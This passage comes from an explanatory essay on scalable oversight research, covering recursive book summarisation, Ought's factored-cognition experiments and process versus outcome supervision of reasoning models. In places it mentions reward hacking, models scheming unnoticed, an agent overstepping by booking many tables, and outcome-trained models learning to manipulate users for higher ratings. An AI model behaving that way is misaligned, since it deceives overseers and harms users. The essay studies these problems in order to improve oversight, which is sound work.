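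This is partly good news for oversight, because the amount of human labelling does not have to grow in proportion to the length of the task. One of the researchers later called this the main point of the work. A model that has learned to combine a dozen summaries can apply the skill at the next level up, where nobody has labelled anything.

Labels from higher in the tree did not help, though they still should have. The last large model, which had trained on the most data from full trees, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had several suspicions about why but could not fully explain it.

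One problem is distribution shift, a difference between the material a model trains on and the material it is given in use. At level 1, the model trains on passage summaries that an earlier version wrote. Training then changes how the model summarises passages, so its level 1 inputs no longer match the ones it trained on. At level 2, the mismatch comes from two levels of changed summaries. The model's own improvement causes this shift, which is also why the researchers worked from the bottom up. They did not measure how much harm the shift did, but more training on passages usually raised the ratings one level up, so the gain from better inputs seems to have outweighed the loss from unfamiliar ones.

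The labels also got worse at the higher levels. When labellers had to read muddled summaries, they agreed less often about which new summary was better. Training on the higher levels before the lower ones are good enough therefore means training on noisy labels.

The mix of tasks may have been wrong too. During reinforcement learning on full trees, only about a third of the tasks were to summarise passages, whereas in a real book about nine in ten are. The best of the full-tree models had lost some quality at the lower levels and gained some at the higher ones. But the last model scored worse at every level, which such a trade-off can't easily explain. The researchers had tuned the large models little because of the expense, and they could not rule out a programming error or bad luck. I don't think this one model shows that labels on composition do harm, but nobody has yet shown that they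 help with books.

### How errors accumulate

Labellers rated the summaries of whole books well below the summaries at any single level of the tree. This would be expected if each step adds a few mistakes and keeps the ones already in its input. A summary can match its input well enough to earn a high rating and still be less accurate about the book than that input was.

Small error rates add up over many passages. If a model summarises each passage correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that 100 summaries are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real errors are rarely independent. A model will probably make several mistakes in a confusing chapter and fewer elsewhere, which leaves more books free of errors than this calculation would give. But each passage summary becomes context for the later ones, so a wrong name in the summary of chapter 2 can spread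 to the summaries of later chapters.

This standard is too strict for most summaries, since few readers would mind a mistake about a minor scene that never reaches the final summary. The number of mistakes in the final summary is a better guide to what they will notice. An event passes through four summaries on its way to the final one. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it accurate, it arrives intact with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about four of 20 such statements in the final summary would be wrong. A book eight times as long needs only about one more level of summaries, which would lower the 81% to 77%.

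*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that call themselves on subtasks, points out that reasoning in a single long chain has the same weakness, since one mistake can spoil everything after it. A tree at least keeps the path from each passage to the answer short. In the book experiment, the labels did more damage than the tree because labellers who saw only the model's input could not notice an error already in it.

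### What a single passage leaves out

Some errors became unavoidable once the program cut up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who read only the same few hundred words could easily have accepted that summary.

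More context from before the passage would settle this example, but it wouldn't help with a clue whose importance becomes clear only later. In a detective novel, chapter 3 might mention that the gardener is left-handed, and the solution in chapter 30 might depend on it. A good summary of chapter 3 leaves the detail out, since nothing so far makes it important, so the model can no longer see it when it reaches chapter 30.

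Themes can disappear even when no single summary contains a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, scattered over many chapters. Each sign is too slight to include in a chapter summary, so the pattern is also missing from any summary written from the chapter summaries. The labellers reported that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

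The six non-fiction books among the 40 support this account. They ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the models' summaries, even though the training books were mainly fiction. In a history or memoir, the main point tends to be explicit and repeated, so a passage loses less when read in isolation. Six books is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that decomposition may work better for reports and manuals than for novels.

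Splitting the task around a specific question could recover some of the lost detail. In a small trial, the researchers put a question about the story into every task in the tree and asked the model to answer it or pass on anything relevant. By their own count, this produced correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. With this method, the summary of chapter 3 would keep the detail about the gardener's left hand, but only if someone already knew to ask about it. The whole tree also has to run again for each question, which takes a lot of computation.

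One of the researchers later described the project as a first experiment in recursive oversight and thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting. For example, a model summarising chapter 2 could send a question about an unfamiliar character to a copy that had read chapter 1. This is much closer to iterated amplification, where each answer shapes the next question. The same researcher expected the simple tree to produce worse summaries than a model trained directly on whole books. Such a gap would matter a great deal for tasks too large for anyone to judge directly, because if the available ways of splitting are poor, developers will fall back on proxies, such as whether a plan earned a high reward when the model carried it out, instead of whether people thought the plan looked good beforehand.

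### Models that read the whole book

Many models can now take in a complete novel. For *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise books as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo* (nearly 600,000 tokens) and used the same two models to judge the summaries. People still split texts that exceed a model's limit, though usually without special training. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two common procedures. One is the tree, now run by prompting a model. In the other, the model keeps a running summary and revises it after each passage, so an event from the first chapter has to survive every later revision, rather than three rounds of merging as in the tree.

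The tree also works better when the model can refer back to the book. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, noted that merging summaries of summaries can amplify false statements. They gave Llama 3.1 models relevant passages from the source at each merging step. On 194 recent books and 151 long legal cases, this generally beat both the plain tree and a single pass over a text cut to fit the model's input limit. The best variant kept the summaries and added key sentences from the original as evidence. Wu and colleagues had wanted something similar for their labellers, but here the model consults the source, and Ou and Lapata scored the results with automatic measures instead of human judges.

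Reading the whole book at once solves the problem of the gardener's hand only if the model uses what it has read. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels and matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it described. They matched Wikipedia's plot summaries in the same way. The Wikipedia summaries left out 22% of chapters, while the models, given the full text, left out 27% on average. Only GPT-5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the human writers. Most of the models also concentrated on the endings, and did so more with the full text than when they worked from memory, given only the title and author. A model did the matching, imperfectly, but it applied the same procedure to both kinds of summary.

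People still wrote better summaries than AI models in a broader comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026). Crowd workers ranked human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The texts included very long documents, science news and European laws. The human summary ranked above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Human summaries scored highest on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. Incoherence had been one of the most obvious faults of the book summaries in 2021. Omissions in a fluent summary are harder to notice, because the reader has to know the book. Stronger models have appeared since the 2026 comparison, and the gap may have narrowed.

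### Whether splitting still helps the judges

A judge can also split the summary instead of the book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues broke 130 model-written summaries of 26 new novels into 3,158 claims. To avoid paying people to read the novels, they hired people who had already read them for pleasure. Each reader was paid $200 to check five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. That is between five and six minutes per claim, which is short enough for a leaf task only if the reader already knows the book.

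The readers found about 90% of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, faithful to the book, and about 70% of those from the weakest. They had the most difficulty with broad statements about theme or style, which they could often judge at once but couldn't support with a particular passage. One wrote that "an accurate citation would be the whole book". The AI judges that Kim and colleagues tried were too unreliable to replace these readers. Even the best judge, which was given the entire book to check each claim, failed to identify many of the false ones.

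When the relevant passage is known, an AI judge can check claims about a book much more accurately from that passage than from the whole text. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, wrote questions about specific passages in 16 novels and had models answer them from the full text. GPT-4o then checked whether each sentence of an answer was true to the book. Given the whole book, it agreed with experts 52.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 91.6% when it was given only the relevant passage of about 4,000 tokens, at about a twentieth of the cost. Crowd workers who read the same passages agreed with the experts only 67.8% of the time, so a short task is not enough to make untrained people reliable.

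The judge in that experiment did not have to find the passage, but in *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, finding it was part of the task. A program cut each summary into small pieces and matched them to the most similar parts of the text. The summary passed only if the judge accepted every piece.

| Judge | Length of text | Accuracy with the whole text | Accuracy piece by piece |
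|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64,000 tokens | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100,000 tokens | 74% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64,000 tokens | 68% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 100,000 tokens | 67% | 50% |

The researchers attribute the difference to accumulating errors, since each extra piece gives a weak judge another chance to reject a sound summary. With 100 summaries at each length, the gains for GPT-5.2 are too small to support a firm conclusion. A newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, scored 83% at both lengths when it read the whole text, which suggests that better judges may need this kind of splitting less.

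The case for splitting is stronger for human judges, since people have not become any faster at reading. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports on a system that links each claim in a summary of several documents to a few words of the source. People took 9 seconds to check a claim this way, compared with 31 seconds when the summary cited a whole passage. Such links help people find false statements quickly, but they cannot show what a summary has left out.

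People can use a checklist to assess a summary if they know beforehand what it ought to contain. *Gavel* (2026) assesses summaries of long legal cases with a list of 26 items. Annotators needed about an hour to fill in the list for one summary, even when they started from GPT-5's attempt. Lawsuits resemble one another enough for such a list to work, but a novel may depend on a detail that no list would include, such as which hand the gardener uses.

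## Answering research questions by supervised steps

Anyone with enough time can check a summary against the book, but no text exists for checking answers to questions like which policies would curb climate change or which career someone should choose. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, wanted to make AI useful for such questions. Its work, like iterated amplification, rested on the factored cognition hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking by dividing it into small, mostly independent pieces. The pieces must be self-contained enough that someone solving one piece of a physics problem does not need to know what the problem is, or even that it is about physics.

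Historical evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *AGISF Week 4* (2023), a set of course notes on AI safety, cites the Moon landings as support because no individual could have managed one. The evidence against it includes tasks whose steps must be done in order, and Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win over a large online team. Neither the Moon landings nor the chess game tests the hypothesis closely, so it needed its own experiments. The Moon landing engineers knew what they were building and spent years on it, and the chess team voted on moves instead of dividing up the analysis.

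### Ten minutes per person

Ben Goldhaber ran one such trial from September to November 2018, with input from Ought. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing a program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem and write notes and code in shared documents. A second player, who had seen none of this, then took over, and so on until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

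Players started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem, or 48 hours in total, so overall they had about as much time as one person would have needed. But the players were spread unevenly, and 15 problems got five players or fewer. The longest relay is stronger evidence of a difficulty with the method. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it, probably because of a single wrong line of code. The ten minutes each player had were too short to understand the program and also find the bug.

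One player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. This fits the hypothesis, but someone first has to understand the whole problem well enough to define such a job, and players could rarely do that in ten minutes.

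Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone. They did not run a controlled comparison, and Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might explain the relays' poor results.

### From doing the work to judging it

Unlike a relay, which passes work along a line, Ought's own experiments used trees, in which each person answered a subquestion without seeing the rest. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees. In March 2019 Ought therefore switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge experts' answers in pieces. Two of its reasons also favour recursive reward modelling: judging an answer is often easier than producing it, and the judgements can serve as a reward.

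In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each gave an answer, one honest and the other false but plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also received an honest and a false answer, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could lie about everything except quotations from the review.

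With six questions per judge, a tree can contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions after three levels. The actual trees were smaller, but one ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. To get results, Ought had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest, a shortcut also used in debate, another method of supervision. Ought had expected players to learn to question well through practice, but many of the strategies they tried suited only these rules and reviews. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on the experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week, and Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

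Ought then simplified the task. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations as evidence against the subclaims. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges assessed each step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

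Judges who saw no evidence guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. That figure depends heavily on how the judges' estimates are combined, and Ought chose the rule after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence that the method would be a useful, if cautious, filter. Under the best rule, a step failed if the most sceptical judge's estimate was below about 23%. When the median estimate had to reach 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Accuracy was 65% for arguments with quotations but no subclaims, almost as high as for the full arguments, so the trial gave no clear evidence that further splitting helps.

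Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In support, the expert quoted the review's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". If S is the claim, q the quotations and t the full text of the review, then in cases like this

P(S | q) > 0.6  but  P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A reader of the whole review could tell that the activists were adults, but only from scattered remarks, and a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. Under a less strict rule, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. These arguments of four or five steps had the same weakness as the bus report, where no question covered the expiring lease.

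In a public question session, Ought's *AMA* (2022), staff said their findings from this period had "seemed brittle" and depended on assumptions about the task. After a failure, they often could not tell whether they had picked a bad task or splitting itself did not work. The trials are therefore hardly evidence for factored cognition and only weak evidence against it, particularly for machines, which can carry out thousands of small steps without tiring.

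### The argument for supervising the process

Ought kept the hypothesis but replaced the people with language models. In 2019 it trained GPT-2 to split estimation questions into steps. For example, the number of cells in a frog can be estimated by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time. By 2022 models had become good enough at small reading tasks for Ought to build a product on them. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the product.

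Long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research produce few outcomes to train AI on, and those outcomes arrive too late. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so AI trained only on outcomes will improve faster at persuasion than at planning. Developers can avoid this by breaking long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own, which people can demonstrate and judge. People already trust some things before seeing them work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though nobody had flown such a telescope before.

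Ought gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. A review of the literature might go like this:

1. Clarify the question, including the type of supplement, the hoped-for benefit and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of several trials), and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
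4. Discard every study that fails one of these tests.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer. If there are none, relax the question and search again.

A trained reader could answer many of the questions in step 3 within minutes, and each answer could serve as a label. Waiting for the outcome would take months and provide very little evidence, because a person who takes iron and feels less tired may have recovered for some other reason.

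Ought called this "far from a great process". One of its faults is that it could miss a rare harm that appears only in much larger observational studies, because it accepts only trials and their summaries. This fault would be hard to notice from the steps alone.

Ought also argued that working in supervised steps is safer, because there is less room for reward hacking when people understand what each part of a system does and train it only for that job. In its question session, Ought added that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect plenty of feedback and to search deliberately for failures. This helps against a part that misbehaves, but less against harmless parts that add up to a harmful plan, as when the agent in the restaurant example booked a table everywhere.

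### Finding and repairing the weak step

Ought tried the approach in Elicit, its AI research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method much like debugging. A developer splits a task into a few steps and runs them on papers whose right answers are known. When an answer is wrong, the developer reads the record of the run to find the step that failed, repairs that step or splits it further, and tests again.

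In Elicit's original method, a small model picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant to the question, and then a larger one, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answered from that paragraph.

One question was whether a medical trial had used a placebo, which helps readers decide how far to trust its results. The original method was right for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 errors were on trials that had used a placebo, and each time the first step had missed the clearest passage about it. The developers had the model consider every paragraph separately and combined the answers with a fixed rule. They also added steps based on their own way of reading, in which the model listed the groups in the trial and judged whether one looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose to 98%. Describing the placebo often requires several passages, so they had the model rank the paragraphs by relevance and answer from the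 top ones. Accuracy on this task rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials.

Records of the runs showed that almost all the gain on the yes-or-no question came from considering every paragraph. The steps copied from human reasoning added almost nothing, because whenever they identified a likely placebo group, they also indicated that patients might know which group they were in, and so returned "unclear". So a step can look sensible to a supervisor and contribute almost nothing. A plain keyword search scored 94% on the same question but described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

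For other questions, the developers fixed the two original steps one at a time. When asked how well participants had kept to their treatment, the original method made 64 errors. In 51 of these, it answered "not mentioned" although the paper did mention it. In all 51, the paragraph chosen in the first step lacked the information. With the right paragraphs, the second step would have scored 77% instead of 53%.

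The developers therefore had the larger model choose the paragraphs as well. They measured how readily it would respond to each one with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of that sentence, the score is their geometric mean:

s = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

A low score suggests that a paragraph contains an answer, so the method kept every paragraph scoring below a threshold. The researchers then improved the answering step by showing the model sample answers written by experts. The model had previously written only that compliance was good, but now it added that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal.

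| Question | Original method | Better choice of paragraphs | Sample answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 55% | 69% |

The developers did not design the steps with the questions in the last row in mind, so the gain on those questions is the best evidence that their repairs also work on new subjects.

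Other reasonable fixes failed. When the model reread the chosen paragraphs together and discarded the irrelevant ones, accuracy on treatment adherence fell from 61% to 54%. Even the best version, which cut false "not mentioned" answers from 51 to 18, increased the opposite mistake from 6 to 12.

Reppert and colleagues could tell good repairs from bad ones because they always had the correct answers. Two hired workers drafted an answer to each question, and a member of Ought's staff decided on the final version, usually after substantial changes. The developers were therefore choosing steps by their results. They would have no correct answers to check against for a question about policy ten years from now, and the experiment doesn't show whether people can find a failing step just by looking at it. Researchers have compared labels on steps with labels on results more directly in mathematics.

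Splitting also made up for how little text models could read at the time. The larger model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, fewer than many papers contain. When given as much of the paper as would fit, it scored 69% on the placebo question, no better than the original method. Current models can read a whole paper at once, which probably removes part of the advantage of splitting, as it did with books.

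Longer inputs do not remove the difficulty of combining answers to subquestions. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Ofir Press and others in which a model got about 40% of full questions wrong even when it had answered all their subquestions correctly.

### Why end-to-end training tends to win

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final result. Ought acknowledged that it almost always beats separately supervised parts on any single measure. A developer can start with a sensible set of steps and let training adjust them all to raise the final score. As the score rises, the steps gradually stop doing the jobs people gave them. Programs for recognising images and processing language were structured systems of this kind until end-to-end systems replaced them, which Ought called "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Reppert and colleagues wrote that,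 without much better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance in their field too.

Ought's best reply is that end-to-end training needs an outcome, and nobody can train a system on the effects a new vaccine will have in thirty years. But developers can instead train it on questions with known answers or on people's ratings of finished reports. Ratings are a proxy for true outcomes, and training on them rewards reports that look right, which is what Ought feared. However, collecting ratings is much easier than designing good steps, so process-based systems may still face competition from end-to-end systems when true outcomes are unavailable.

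Ought also suggested that a process-based system could keep itself process-based. If one part proposed a change merely because it raised the overall score, another part would reject it for blurring the roles of the parts. A commenter asked why a company under pressure to improve its results would build in such a check, and Ought's argument includes no convincing reason. The commenter thought separate parts might survive for a more practical reason, which is that they can save money. The maker of a robotic arm, for example, can combine a general vision model with a general movement model more cheaply than it can train one system to do everything. Another commenter doubted that thousands of lines of human-designed steps would be easier to understand than a system trained towards a single known goal.

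Ought thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy. In its question session a few months later, Ought accepted that developers would have to use some end-to-end training.

### Elicit and later research agents

In 2020 Ought hoped to test deeper trees of argument on whole collections of books. It instead put its effort into Elicit, partly because real users would show it which tasks were worth splitting. Ought said in 2022 that it built Elicit from parts based on human reasoning and generally did not train it end to end. According to *Elicit: Language Models as Research Assistants* (2022), Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022. By August it had about 10,000. In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), sold it the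 intellectual property and transferred most of the staff to it (Ought, 2023). Elicit announced $9 million in funding and more than 200,000 monthly users.

Users told Ought that Elicit saved them an hour or two a week. This is good evidence that the steps are useful for reading papers, where a researcher can check each answer against the text. We can infer little from it about forecasting or policy, which Ought originally wanted the method for. Elicit's tool for systematic reviews, introduced in 2025, still resembles the iron example. It searches for papers, screens them against stated criteria and extracts data with supporting quotations, and the user can correct each stage.

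Developers mostly trained general research agents end to end instead of supervising each step. OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports with citations, in February 2025. OpenAI trained it end to end with reinforcement learning, so the model learned for itself which steps to take. Some training tasks had known answers. For more open-ended ones, a grading model used rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. The objection about end-to-end training was therefore largely right about how such agents learn to do the work. But a rubric divides the evaluation into short questions, much as Ought began to do in 2019, when it switched from splitting the work to splitting its evaluation.

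Many agents also split their own work while they run. In the research tool that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead model divides a question among helper models that search at the same time. When the lead model gave vague instructions, the helpers duplicated one another's searches. Ought's volunteers had a similar problem. Other systems take a project through fixed stages, from ideas and plans to code and analysis, and some allow only variations on code that people have already written. All these systems split the work in order to get it done, and a person need not judge any of the pieces.

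Supervision of steps has returned as an addition to outcome-based training. Chen and colleagues found it across the research on agents, in the form of denser training signals. If another model supplies those signals, training gets quick feedback even though no person has looked at any of the steps.

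## Labelling each step of a mathematical solution

Researchers can use mathematics to test whether supervising steps gives better results than supervising the outcome, which nobody could check for a policy question. A textbook problem has a known answer that a computer can check instantly, and a competent reader can judge every line of the working. Researchers can therefore train one model on answers and another on steps, then compare the models' answers and reasoning.

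### One mistake in ten steps

Suppose a model has to solve this problem: "A theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats. It sells two thirds of its seats on Friday and all of them on Saturday. A quarter of the tickets sold are for children and cost £4, and the rest cost £8. Hiring the theatre costs £600 a night. How much money is left?" The right answer is £900, but the model answers £980.

| Step | The model's working | Label from the final answer | Are the steps so far right? |
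|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 seats | wrong | yes |
| 2 | 180 × 2/3 = 120 tickets on Friday | wrong | yes |
| 3 | 180 tickets on Saturday | wrong | yes |
| 4 | 120 + 180 = 300 tickets | wrong | yes |
| 5 | 300 ÷ 4 = 75 children's tickets | wrong | yes |
| 6 | 300 − 75 = 235 other tickets | wrong | no |
| 7 | 235 × £8 = £1,880 | wrong | no |
| 8 | 75 × £4 = £300 | wrong | no |
| 9 | £1,880 + £300 = £2,180 | wrong | no |
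| 10 | £2,180 − 2 × £600 = £980 | wrong | no |

Suppose a ten-step solution reaches a wrong answer, and its only mistake is a subtraction in step 6. If the only label marks the final answer wrong, training on it makes the model less likely to write each of the ten steps, including the nine that contain no new error. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

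With enough attempts, a training program can work this out from final answers alone. Suppose the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, independently, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. When step 6 is right, the other nine steps are also right with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Correct subtraction therefore earns more reward on average, even though the model is still penalised 37% of the time for a mistake elsewhere. In a solution of 100 such steps, a correct step leads to a right answer only 0.6% of the time, so the program needs far more attempts to detect the difference between a good step and a bad one.

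A person labelling the steps would read down to step 6 and mark it as the first mistake. That mark determines all ten labels in the last column, and the five "yes" labels keep the correct steps from being penalised for the later mistake.

Developers can train a reward model on either kind of label. An outcome reward model learns from final answers to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. A process reward model learns from step labels to predict whether the steps so far are right. Developers can use either model to pick the best of many solutions or to reward another model during training.

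### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison on problems much like the theatre one, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing.

The outcome-based version began with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated this for up to five rounds. The process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. On the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its most common answer was taken as final. The outcome-based version got 23.5% of the problems wrong and the process-based version 22.3%. The results were close,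 but the outcome-based version used one to four tokens of human labelling per training problem, compared with hundreds for the full solutions.

The reasoning differed more. Annotators checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-based version and 11.4% of those from the process-based one. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. Training on final answers rewards this solution as much as a sensible one.

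To train a process reward model, the researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. After discarding about a fifth of the data as unreliable, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

| How the model was trained | How its solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
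| On final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| On human solutions, then scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
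| On human solutions, then scores from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Both kinds of reward model helped a lot, but the step labels added little. Choosing solutions with the process reward model instead of the outcome reward model lowered the share of wrong answers by 0.7 percentage points, or about nine test problems. The difference in reasoning errors is too small to interpret, because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 3.5% reasoning error rate in the table would be 0.5% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators objected to it, and 6.5% if one objection were enough.

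The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. This also explains why training on the outcome reward model's scores, in the sixth row, produced far fewer reasoning errors than training on the final answers.

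They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, a model that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings. An outcome reward model trained on those ratings would learn to reward the manipulation, but a person judging the steps could object to it.

### Eighty times as many labels

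In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a collection of much harder competition problems, and this time the process reward model did better. They collected about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as DeepMind had. A model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with about 72% for the outcome reward model.

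According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model grew as they chose from more solutions per problem. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that looks convincing, so this is good evidence that the process reward model was less likely to choose one.

The two results are compatible. On GSM8K, the outcome reward model had already learned to check the steps, so step labels could add little. Competition problems need longer and harder arguments, so a final answer gives less information about any one step. A solution to a hard problem may also contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, and the outcome reward model then learns to score such mistakes as correct. The GSM8K study also used fewer than 10,000 step labels, which may have been too few to show a difference. OpenAI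 also used a stronger model. Because the studies differed in several ways, comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

The OpenAI team chose solutions for labelling with active learning, which means asking people about the examples expected to improve the reward model most. This made the labels considerably more useful. The result is encouraging for slow or expensive judgements, because a developer can get more from the same hours of labelling by choosing carefully what people look at.

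OpenAI also described the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Here the tax was negative because the method that rewarded human-approved reasoning also produced better answers. OpenAI said it was unknown how far this would generalise beyond mathematics. Within two years, the leading methods in mathematics had moved away from rewarding human-approved reasoning.

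### What outcomes can teach in principle

Step labels might have helped because outcomes contain too little information, or because existing methods used that information badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the shortage of information is limited. They start with N recorded attempts at a task, each H steps long, with only a total score for each attempt. Their procedure recovers scores for the steps:

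1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the rule for scoring steps whose scores add up most closely to the recorded totals.
3. Use this rule to fill in the missing step scores on the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any method that needs step scores.

A policy is a way of choosing steps, such as a model's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule predicts the average total score of any policy with an error no larger than a constant times

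H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / N )

Here |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the old policy, which produced the recorded attempts, took it. If the new policy takes a step in half its attempts and the old one took it in 5%, C is at least 10. If the old policy never took that step, C is infinite and the result gives no guarantee.

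The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the true step scores, that the true scoring rule is among the candidates, and that the recorded attempts are independent. Under these assumptions, the amount of data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds the amount needed to learn from steps by at most a polynomial factor in the task's length, H, so the gap does not grow exponentially.

A polynomial factor can still be large. With everything else fixed, making a task ten times longer multiplies H^(3/2) by about 32, and N must grow a thousandfold to cancel this out. The formula is an upper limit, so many tasks may need much less data. But "no harder" does not mean that one label on a long solution is as useful as a label on each step.

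The coverage assumption is also more demanding for language models than for board games. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so a new policy may play unrecorded games and still reach only positions that appear in recorded ones. For a language model, the situation usually includes all the text so far, which only one sequence of words can produce. Covering every situation then means covering every complete solution, and the theorem loses its main advantage unless different texts can be treated as equivalent.

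The theorem is also limited to recorded attempts, whereas a model often has to explore for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem that existing methods can easily learn by exploring if they get a reward at each step, but not if they get only the outcome.

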